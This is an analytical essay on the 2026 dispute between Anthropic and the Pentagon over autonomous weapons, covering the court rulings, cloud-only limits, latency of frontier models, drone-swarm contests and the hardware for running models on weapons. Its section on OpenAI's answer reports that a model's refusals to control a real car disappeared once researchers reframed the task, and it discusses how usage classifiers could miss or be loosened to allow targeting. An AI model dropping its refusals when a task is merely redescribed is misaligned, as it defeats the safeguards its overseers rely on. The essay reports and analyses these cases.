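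Amodei can accept all of this, since he objected only to what the models could do "today". But the faster they improve, the sooner Anthropic has to say what would be good enough, and his statement gives no error rate or test that would lift the ban. Average scores may also be the wrong measure, because GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly perfect at telling birds from intruders in ordinary conditions, but not when somebody tried to fool it.

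The Pentagon replied, according to CBS News, that its internal policy already restricts fully autonomous weapons, so the contract did not need to. If Claude is as unreliable as Anthropic fears, the realistic testing that Directive 3000.09 requires should reveal this, and the weapon would never be fielded. The military finds faults in other equipment this way, and its testers know more about battlefields than Anthropic does.

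Such tests are weakest in the areas where models fail. Alblas and colleagues note that testers cannot try every possible input to a vision model, so they have to judge it on a finite sample. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that certification procedures were developed for conventional weapons and offer few standards for AI. Testing would catch a model that fails often, but it could easily miss one that fails rarely or only when an enemy has worked out how to trick it.

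### The research offer and the drone-swarm bid

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He told CBS that Anthropic had suggested prototyping the weapons "in a sandbox", meaning a closed test environment, but that officials were not interested "unless they could do whatever they want right from the beginning". This is only Anthropic's account of the negotiation, which had just failed.

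Anthropic's bid in a Pentagon contest during the same negotiations gives a better idea of which military uses it would accept. The contest offered $100 million for technology to control drone swarms by voice. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, which carries a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic proposed using Claude to turn a commander's intent into digital instructions and to coordinate the fleet, but not to select targets or make decisions about weapons. Anthropic also proposed a joint programme to develop and evaluate autonomous weapons safely. The Pentagon did not choose the bid, and Bloomberg could not find out why.

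One of the sources said Anthropic did not think the work would cross its red line, even though it could eventually produce lethal swarms, because a person could still monitor the system and stop it. That red line is narrower than the definition in Directive 3000.09, which counts supervised weapons such as the Phalanx gun as autonomous. Anthropic's ban covers weapons that take people out of the loop "entirely", so it may not cover supervised ones.

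The bid also suggests that Anthropic focuses more on Claude's task than on the weapon as a whole. Claude could relay orders and coordinate the drones in a swarm that killed autonomously, as long as another company's software picked the targets and a person could call off the swarm. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, in which Anthropic doubts that Claude would be safe even "to support lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic declined to comment on the bid.

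## The Pentagon's case against limits set by suppliers

In his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's own rules forbid. He put the instruction under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That court heard one of Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon.

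Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's AI work, negotiated with Anthropic over the clause for three months. He explained his reasons to the online magazine Pirate Wires (2026) in early March, days after the talks failed.

### Who decides how the military uses force

Military officers answer to an elected President and an elected Congress, which writes the laws, but nobody elects the people who write a company's terms of service. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

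Even someone who shares Anthropic's worry about autonomous weapons has reason to take this argument seriously. A company that can forbid one lawful use can forbid another, and the next company's objections might be much harder to sympathize with. Its executives might, for example, refuse to let a model help defend an ally they disliked, and voters could not remove them if people died as a result.

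Amodei agrees with much of this. In his February statement he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He treats the two exceptions as fixed conditions of sale, based partly on what Claude can do reliably. The distinction between fixed conditions and ad hoc limits matters little to the Pentagon, because either can stop a commander from using Claude for something lawful.

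The weak point in the Pentagon's argument is that the department can itself rewrite Directive 3000.09, which contains the main US rules on autonomous weapons. A contract clause that allows any lawful use therefore leaves the limits on such weapons largely to the Pentagon. Amodei says the law has not caught up with AI. A defender of the Pentagon can reply that Congress, not a supplier, should fix that, but Congress is slow and Hegseth gave Anthropic a three-day deadline.

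### Exceptions that nobody can list in advance

When Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of terms restricting what he could do with Anthropic's models, including a ban on planning strikes with missiles or bombs. During the talks, he used scenarios to try to show Anthropic what such terms could mean in a war. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night, too many for people to shoot down, and an AI system could destroy them with a laser. Anthropic agreed to an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away and no human can react in time. By Michael's account, Anthropic said this might be an exception too, but told him to "just call me every time something happens and you need an exception".

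Anthropic has called that account "patently false". Michael gave a similar account in a court declaration and says 20 people in the room could confirm it. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but his objection doesn't depend on the phone call. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he said. An officer facing a case that nobody foresaw would have to guess whether the contract allowed it. If the Pentagon bought from several companies with different limits, the answer would also depend on which model the software used.

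The objection was stronger in August 2025 than in February 2026, when Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions and was insisting on only two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both of Michael's scenarios involve shooting down incoming drones and missiles. Directive 3000.09 already has a category for supervised systems that do this, and a contract could have exempted the same category. Anthropic and the Pentagon would still have disagreed about autonomous attack and about situations neither had foreseen.

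### A model that stops in the middle of an operation

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with the help of the software contractor Palantir, which uses Claude. Michael says that an Anthropic executive later asked someone at Palantir how Claude was used in the raid, and implied that Anthropic might withdraw the software or add a guardrail if it disapproved. Michael calls this the "trigger point" of the talks, because troops in a later operation might lose a tool they were relying on. Anthropic says the account is false. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found it undisputed that before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

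In a four-page memo on March 2, the main justification for the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to back the government in the Washington case, argues more generally that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology may create an operational risk without intending sabotage.

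Software that stops working during an attack does endanger troops, even if it stops for ethical reasons. But a model that fires at the wrong target also endangers them, and the Pentagon's argument leaves that out. A known limit is also less dangerous than an unexpected one, because a commander can plan to use something else. The worst case is probably a refusal that no contract mentions, which happens when a model trained to avoid harm misjudges a lawful request.

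### The military case for local computing

Michael does not deny that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons. His main example is Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield with some of its weapons in orbit. It would have to stop missiles flying at five times the speed of sound, which travel roughly 150 kilometres in the 90 seconds that Michael allows for a response. AI might distinguish a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to fire. He argues that the system has to be automated because it is impractical to station people in orbit to do this.

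This is a good argument for automation, and so against Anthropic's limit, but a weaker one against a cloud-only limit. Over a working link, a signal can reach a data centre and return in well under a second, which leaves most of the 90 seconds for the model. The case for local computing depends on the link failing, which CSIS found in its study of edge AI that armies expect. An enemy planning a missile attack would have good reason to jam or destroy the shield's links first, and a shield that needed a distant model would then fail during the attack.

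A local copy also protects the military from its supplier. A crew using a remote model loses access whether the enemy jams the link or the company suspends the account. If the weights are on the Pentagon's own computer, neither can take the model away.

Yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms, which exclude edge devices, on the day it turned against Anthropic. Presumably it did not regard frontier models on drones as an urgent need, or it expected to get them from someone else. Either way, the cloud-only limit probably made little difference to the Pentagon in February, but it would matter more if frontier models became useful on board drones.

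### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. One was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, review decisions under that act. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, the court upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one.

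Under the act, a supply-chain risk is the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave these verbs their broad dictionary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. (CCIA is a technology trade association that had joined a brief for Anthropic.) A supplier therefore needs no bad motive to be a risk, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as the majority wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude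 Supply Label* (2026).

The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The judges pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic admits it trains into the model, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and to a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation abroad. Anthropic replied that it has no remote off switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

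The act permits an exclusion only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break", because otherwise the Pentagon would have had to examine every use of Claude by each of its main contractors. Anthropic also objected that it should have had advance notice, but the judges considered any error harmless because the company had contested the decision afterwards and lost.

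The evidence of past refusals may be weaker than it sounds. In California, government lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The model refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. She also found that the ban on lethal autonomous warfare was purely a contract term, which Anthropic could not enforce technically, so the term itself cannot have made Claude refuse anything.

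Still, nobody can list in advance everything a model trained to weigh helpfulness against harm will refuse to do. The appeals court majority was also inclined to defer to the government on national security. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges left it to the President and the Secretary to balance the competing risks.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

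Judge Karen Henderson drew the opposite conclusion from the same list of verbs. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe hostile acts, so she read "manipulate", which comes after them, as a hostile act too, deliberately subversive and deceptive. She did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She had already said at the hearing in May that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

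Her reading of the text is persuasive, because Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage if "manipulate" covered any control over how a product works. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the law's legislative history also points to a narrower meaning. In the majority's favour, Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 act, where the older law at issue in California has "an adversary", which suggests that it wanted the newer act to reach further.

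Henderson also worried that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She wrote that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable is "not only a risk but a certainty".

### The California ruling and the request for a rehearing

Four weeks earlier, on August 27, Judge Lin had ruled for Anthropic under the older law, section 3252 of the military code. Congress defined supply-chain risk in that law as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that narrower definition. The two courts therefore do not necessarily disagree about what the laws mean.

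They do disagree about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Michael had complained in his memo that the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also saw government conduct that did not fit a real fear of sabotage. In February Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

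The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but did not think the advocacy had caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had called for limits since its founding, and the Pentagon still included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic only after the company refused the clause.

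Each court can find support in Michael's memo, which cites both the contract terms and the press. Lin's evidence makes it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, but the majority's reasoning did not depend on whether they did, because its definition also covers honest suppliers.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch, which is a small basis for a forecast. The exclusion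 remains in effect while the request is pending.

### Why the Pentagon did not just choose another supplier

Anthropic's supporters reply that if the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have bought from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that he had many other vendors. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude, and OpenAI signed within hours of the break. Nobody in the California case disputed that the Pentagon may pick its own supplier. Before March 2, the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain risk from Anthropic, and it had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two restrictions were in force.

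This is a strong argument against the designation but a much weaker one against the any-lawful-use clause, because a customer who is free to buy elsewhere is also free to make the clause a condition of buying. Lawfare took roughly this view soon after the break, granting that Claude raised some real concerns about vendor reliability but finding serious legal problems with Hegseth and Trump's actions.

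Changing suppliers would also have been slow. Contractors build Claude into their products, so the Pentagon could not have removed it just by ending its own contract, and the department allowed 180 days for the removal. As long as a military depends this heavily on a model, a supplier's refusal comes closer to the veto that Hegseth complained about. Amodei's offer to help with the switch would have reduced this danger, but the Pentagon would have had to trust him to keep his word.

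The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before they approve it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests would miss hidden faults. Neither side is quite consistent about how far it trusts testing. The Pentagon trusts its tests to catch an unreliable weapon, but not a model that might refuse an order. People who side with Anthropic expect tests to find a model's rare refusals, even though they doubt that tests can find a weapon's rare failures.

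### When the customer treats a safeguard as a risk

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI's cloud-only limit. In the majority's terms, a company that runs classifiers on its own service controls how the product operates and declines to allow some uses. That fits the definition of a supply-chain risk at least as well as Anthropic's conduct does, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, while OpenAI could change its safeguards during an operation. Such a change is close to what Michael feared in his memo.

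The Pentagon has not designated OpenAI, which accepted "all lawful purposes" and got the Pentagon to accept its safety stack. But if a classifier blocked a lawful strike, the Secretary could cite the same definition against OpenAI, though the Secretary would also have to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. That possibility gives a developer a reason to loosen the classifier beforehand, and the public would probably never learn of the change.

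The obvious remedy for a customer who sees the supplier's control as the danger is to keep a copy of the weights on its own computers, which a cloud-only limit prevents. The copy would still refuse some requests, and it would become outdated unless the developer supplied new versions. To remove those refusals, the Pentagon would need the right and the skill to retrain the model, and the developer would then have only the contract to limit how the model is used.

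## Whether a model in the cloud can direct a weapon

In its February post, OpenAI wrote that its cloud service "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". If that is right, a developer can prevent its model from powering such weapons just by keeping the weights in a data centre. Anthropic had come across the same argument in its talks with the Pentagon and rejected it.

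### The compromise that Anthropic turned down

According to an unnamed source familiar with the talks, cited in The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, someone suggested that the Pentagon could promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of drones and other weapons. The idea was that Claude might summarise intelligence before an operation but would not make the decision to kill, so Anthropic would have no part in a drone's deadly mistakes.

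Anthropic answered that in modern military systems the line between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient". Battlefield networks can link drones to one another and to data centres. Drones must be able to survive on their own, but an army will want to keep them connected to its most powerful models whenever it can, because a better connection makes the drones more intelligent.

The objection is a good one, but "gradient" describes only part of the situation. The location of the weights is still fairly clear-cut, and an inspector could check it. The degree to which a cloud model's answers determine what a drone does varies. The model might advise a commander to watch a certain road, or it might send a drone the position of a truck to attack, with nobody checking. The weights are in the same data centre in both cases. Anthropic had reason to think such links were realistic, since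 it had bid to coordinate drones with Claude.

The cloud question does not seem to have ended the talks. According to The Atlantic's source, Hegseth's team offered on the last morning to delete phrases like "as appropriate" from its pledges on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the deal collapsed that afternoon because the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans. If so, the two sides may have been close to a plain ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons, which would have made the model's location much less important. But this is one person's account, and it fits poorly with the Pentagon's public insistence on being allowed every lawful use.

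### How much delay each stage allows

A cloud model can help with a stage of an attack only if its answer arrives before the situation has changed too much. The figures here are rough and depend on the target.

| Stage | Delay it usually allows | Could a cloud model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Hours for a building, minutes or less for a vehicle | Yes |
| Identify | Minutes for a building, seconds for a moving vehicle | Usually |
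| Decide | Hours in a planned attack, seconds in close defence | Yes, except in the fastest cases |
| Strike | Minutes while a weapon is far away, milliseconds at the end | Only the early part |
| Assess | Minutes or hours | Yes |

If a drone sends a picture of a vehicle to a data centre and the answer comes back half a second later, a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) will have travelled 15 metres. That does not matter to an analyst who only wants to know whether the vehicle is a tank, but it matters for a munition about to hit, because 15 metres could be the distance to the next vehicle behind. If a program answered in 20 milliseconds, the vehicle would have moved only 60 centimetres.

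Half a second is also optimistic for a frontier model. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four frontier models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a car park, with a person's foot over the brake. Each model chose the steering and speed from camera images, and the car could keep moving while the model worked out the next command. The median time between a model's last use of its tools and its next driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second would cover 147 metres in 4.9 seconds and 666 metres in 22.2 seconds.

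The Corolla was moving at little more than walking pace, but it typically travelled about 4 metres between the last picture Astra had seen and the moment Astra's command took effect. Astra was the only model to finish the 127-metre course. It succeeded on its second attempt, taking nearly five minutes, where a person would need less than one. Ramabadran and colleagues ran the models through ordinary coding tools at a medium level of reasoning, so a system built for speed would do better. They also gave each model only one series of attempts.

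Most of the delay presumably came from the models' own computation, because a network round trip usually takes well under a second. Running the same model in the car would have removed only the network delay, and a slower computer might have added more than that. At present a frontier model is too slow for the last moments of an attack wherever it runs, so the argument that autonomy needs a model on board rests mainly on the risk of jamming.

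Armies can avoid the delay by dividing the work between the weapon and the cloud. Transformer reports that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often carry a small vision model on a very cheap computer. That model makes the split-second judgments, such as whether an object is a target, and the cloud handles the rest. It also quotes Hayden Field of The Verge, whose source knew about the AI companies' negotiations with the Pentagon. Field wrote that even if a local machine carries out most decisions to kill, most of the earlier decisions involve powerful algorithms in the cloud.

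A weapon that works like this can still be fully autonomous, because the definition in Directive 3000.09 does not depend on where the computer is. If a cloud model picks out a truck and a drone attacks it with no further human decision, the two together have selected and engaged a target. The software on the drone could come from a different company, which would make it harder to say whose model directed the weapon.

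### When the link fails

The makers of a cloud-dependent drone must decide in advance what it does when it loses its link. If it turns back or circles until the link returns, it is autonomous only while connected. If it continues with its last instruction, it may attack a target that the cloud model chose several minutes earlier, such as a truck that may since have parked beside a bus. If an onboard program takes over the search, the weapon is autonomous without the frontier model, but only as capable as that program.

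OpenAI's premise is true of a weapon that has to go on choosing targets with a frontier model after an enemy has cut its link, but not of one whose users can count on the link. For years, American crews in the United States flew Predator drones over Afghanistan by satellite, although a second crew near the runway usually handled take-off and landing because of the satellite delay. An AI model in a data centre could in principle replace the distant crew, as the guest writers on Astral Codex Ten argued.

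How much protection the cloud-only limit gives therefore depends on the enemy. Russia or China would probably jam communications heavily, so an autonomous weapon that relied on a distant model would work poorly against them. It might work well most of the time against an enemy with little electronic warfare capability, and most of the people the United States has attacked with drones so far have had little.

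### The Pentagon's drone-swarm contest

The contest in which Anthropic bid shows how close a language model can come to a weapon without choosing targets. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The contest opened on January 13, 2026, with up to $100 million in awards. According to the unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the Pentagon wanted software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for a fleet of autonomous vehicles.

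Companies had until January 25 to apply. The contest consists of short development rounds, each harder than the last. Companies must join in the first round and complete each one to enter the next. Emil Michael promised that companies that performed well would move straight into follow-on contracts.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the autonomous warfare group, wanted commanders to state in plain language the effects they sought, the limits, the timing and the priorities. He also said the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. Another official said the software would directly affect the fleet's lethality.

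OpenAI took part in a US drone swarm trial through two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, form part of the weapons or have authority over targets. The bids reportedly used OpenAI's open-weight models, which the two companies could run on their own computers, so a rule about OpenAI's cloud would not apply to that use.

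Google advanced in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest but told the government on February 11 that it would not continue, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Records that Bloomberg saw show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, which suggests, but does not prove, that the review was the reason. Five days later, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's SpaceX and its AI subsidiary, xAI, were competing. Musk had signed a 2015 open letter that urged the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons.

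The Pentagon has not announced any winners. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) carries the Pentagon's November 19 statement, which says that the programme has advanced and that the results will become public when the contest is complete. The stated aim is to let one operator direct a mixed fleet with less work. The statement gives no performance figures, so nobody outside the contest can tell how often the software misunderstands an order.

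Translating speech tolerates some delay. A commander who takes five seconds to give an order can usually wait a few more for the drones to respond, so a cloud model could do the job wherever the link holds. But translation sometimes involves targeting, which is a harder problem. If the commander says "hit the launcher at the crossroads", the model only has to pass on the commander's choice. If the commander says "stop anything that crosses the bridge", someone or something has to list what counts as "anything" and decide whether to include ambulances. A model that writes that list helps decide who gets attacked, even if it never sees a picture of the bridge.

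A person directing many drones at once also has less time to supervise each one. If one person commands 100 drones and each needs a decision every ten minutes, that person must make a decision every six seconds on average. Donovan's condition that the human should always know what the system is doing would be hard to meet at that rate. The obvious remedy is to let the software make more decisions, and a cloud model is fast enough for many of them.

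### Language models in target planning

A cloud model can easily plan an attack hours ahead, and the military already uses language models for this. The best-known example is Maven, which includes Claude. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban on Claude's developer, Anthropic.

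The phrase could mean that Claude picked out buildings in satellite images, or that it summarised reports about places an analyst had already chosen. The public record does not establish that US forces attacked any particular target because a language model suggested it. Anthropic may not know either. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether its tools had played a part in a US strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

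The host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast made a similar complaint when introducing Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven. He said AI was letting US forces in Iran strike "at unprecedented speed and scale", but that the government would not tell the public which systems it was using, what they did or whether they worked.

The contracts that The Intercept obtained are stronger evidence of intent. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed them in July 2025, and all of them provide for refining frontier models for uses such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems", a term that could cover a supply truck as well as an armed drone. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast some doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the Pentagon.

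OpenAI is open about its interest in targeting. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy and a former senior Pentagon official, told a conference in April that AI's effects on national security work could range from easier paperwork to "potentially revolutionizing the targeting cycle". She also says in Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) that no large language model, including OpenAI's, is foolproof, and that the government will have to train a generation of analysts and service members to keep using their own judgment.

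That training may matter more than where the model runs. Schneider took from his conversation with Horowitz that the real dangers have less to do with killer drones than with generals who trust their dashboards too much. A wrong entry on a target list takes longer to kill anyone than a wrong decision on board a drone, so people have more time to catch it. But staff who have seen the system be right several hundred times in a row will probably check less carefully. A list can also spread one mistake across many attacks, for example if the model works from an old map on which a school is still shown as part of a military base.

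### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI has always relied on more than where the model runs. It also cites its contract, classifiers and staff with security clearances, which could all apply to a cloud model that sends targets to a drone.

This is a reasonable answer to Anthropic's objection, but it changes the purpose of the cloud-only limit. The post treats the cloud as a physical barrier that makes fully autonomous weapons impossible under the contract. In the fuller answer, the cloud is mainly a place where OpenAI can monitor use, so the limit protects only as well as the monitoring works. It is doubtful that a classifier could tell whether an analyst will read the sentence "the vehicle on the left is a missile launcher" or a drone will act on it, because the sentence is the same in both cases.

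The model's refusals have the same weakness. In the driving experiment, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive when the set-up emphasised that the car was real, and it kept refusing when the researchers assured it that a licensed driver was supervising. It drove on every attempt after they changed the tools and described the task differently. Ramabadran and colleagues also cite a separate test in which Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm. Neither experiment involved weapons or the version of the model that OpenAI supplies to the Pentagon, but they suggest that a model's willingness to control a machine depends heavily on how someone presents the task.

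In the July principles, OpenAI puts more weight on the people who receive the model's answers. It says it should help design tools that make it practical to review, intervene and switch the system off where the risks to human judgment are significant. This approach would address overtrusted target lists as well as drones, wherever the model ran. OpenAI has not published an example of such a tool in military use.

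The Pentagon's own interests may do more than the logic of the cloud-only limit to keep cloud models out of autonomous weapons. An official who shares Emil Michael's fear of losing a model in the middle of an operation is unlikely to build a weapon that stops choosing targets when OpenAI suspends an account. That official has much less reason to keep a cloud model out of target planning, because staff who lose the model for an hour can continue with the list they already have.

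## Whether a frontier model fits on a weapon's own computer

An official who fears losing access to a cloud model during an operation would rather have a copy on board. Whether the model fits depends mostly on how much memory the weapon's computer has and how fast the processor can read it, and then on how much power the weapon can supply, how much heat it can shed and how much weight it can carry. A small drone cannot hold the largest models, though a ship could. But models small enough for a drone keep matching what the largest ones could do about a year earlier.

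### Memory and speed

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all its weights in memory. Engineers call the number of weights the model's parameters. Each one takes up a certain number of bits, and there are eight bits in a byte, so:

memory for the weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs about 4 GB of memory, which a good phone has. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their frontier models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon Ergo highest among American open-weight models. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would need about 550 GB at 4 bits each.

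A language model writes its answer one word-piece at a time (a short word or a part of a longer one). For every word-piece the processor has to read the weights from memory again, and this takes longer than the calculations. So for a single user:

top speed = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per word-piece

Memory bandwidth is how much data the processor can read each second. With 4 GB of weights and a bandwidth of 100 GB per second, the model can generate at most about 25 word-pieces a second. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) considers a model with 70 billion parameters that takes up 38 GB. A laptop chip that reads 400 GB per second generates 10 or 11 word-pieces a second with this model. A data-centre chip generates about 90, but costs twenty times as much and draws forty times the power. Data centres can justify such chips because one reading of the weights can serve many users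 at once, whereas a drone usually handles only its own requests.

Real speeds are lower than this ceiling. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a laptop slows down by 30 to 50 percent once the model is working with more than about 10,000 tokens, the small units into which it breaks text and images. Keeping track of those tokens also takes extra memory. A model typically turns each image into hundreds of tokens, so a drone's camera would reach 10,000 quickly.

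Many current models also reason at length before they answer. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes running a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on his own hardware. The model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. It produced 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens for the drawing, at about 20 tokens a second. He had left the reasoning at its default setting, which is the highest, and lower settings are faster.

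### Power, heat and weight

TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) recorded that a desktop computer's graphics processor drew 64 watts and its main processor 6 while running the same Alibaba model. A ship or a truck could easily supply 70 watts. But a small camera drone needs roughly 100 watts to stay in the air, so another 70 would shorten its flight by about 40 percent. The computer and its cooling system also add weight.

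Manufacturers make computers that use less power for robots and vehicles, and CSIS gives Nvidia's Jetson series as an example. According to Nvidia's specifications, one of the smaller Jetson modules has 8 GB of memory, reads about 100 GB per second and draws at most 25 watts. The largest module launched in 2025 has 128 GB, reads 273 GB per second and draws up to 130 watts. The small module could hold a model with 8 billion parameters, and the large one could hold a model with 120 billion. A model the size of Ergo would need the memory of five of the large modules.

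Hardware prices are not much of an obstacle to running models below frontier size. *OpenJarvis* (2026) profiled models on ordinary computers and found that machines costing $599 to $999 could run models of up to about 9 billion parameters. Machines that could run models of about 120 billion parameters cost $1,999 to $8,900, far less than most missiles cost.

A warship or a large uncrewed aircraft could carry a small server instead of a module, with enough memory for a trillion-parameter model. The main barrier to running a frontier model on these platforms is that its developer will not hand over the weights.

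### Three ways to shrink a model

Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory to a quarter, and since there is less to read, the model can run up to four times as fast. It also introduces a rounding error in every weight. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates, without a controlled test, that using 4 bits usually lowers a model's score by 1 to 3 points on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests by the company Artificial Analysis (2026). That loss would be small, since the best laptop-sized models scored about 47 at the time. A developer can avoid most of it by preparing a model for 4 bits before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models. *Silicon Showdown* (2026), a study of consumer hardware, describes a newer 4-bit format designed to be nearly as accurate as 16 bits.

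Going much lower does more damage. TerminalBytes also tried a 1-bit version of the Alibaba model and called the result "brain damage". Even milder compression can cause faults that an average score hardly shows. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026), who ran such models in a small software company, reports that they sometimes get stuck in endless loops or make things up, most often after quantisation to fit a consumer graphics card. Ellis still does not trust them unsupervised. A loop that occurs once in a thousand tasks would barely change a test score, but a weapon stuck in one during flight would stop making decisions.

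Distillation means training a small model on a large model's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its large R1 model to train a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters this way. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists the distilled model at 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 47 percent, and OpenAI's o1, released seven weeks before the distilled model, scored 75 percent. The distilled model therefore closed about half the gap between the ordinary Qwen model and the frontier.

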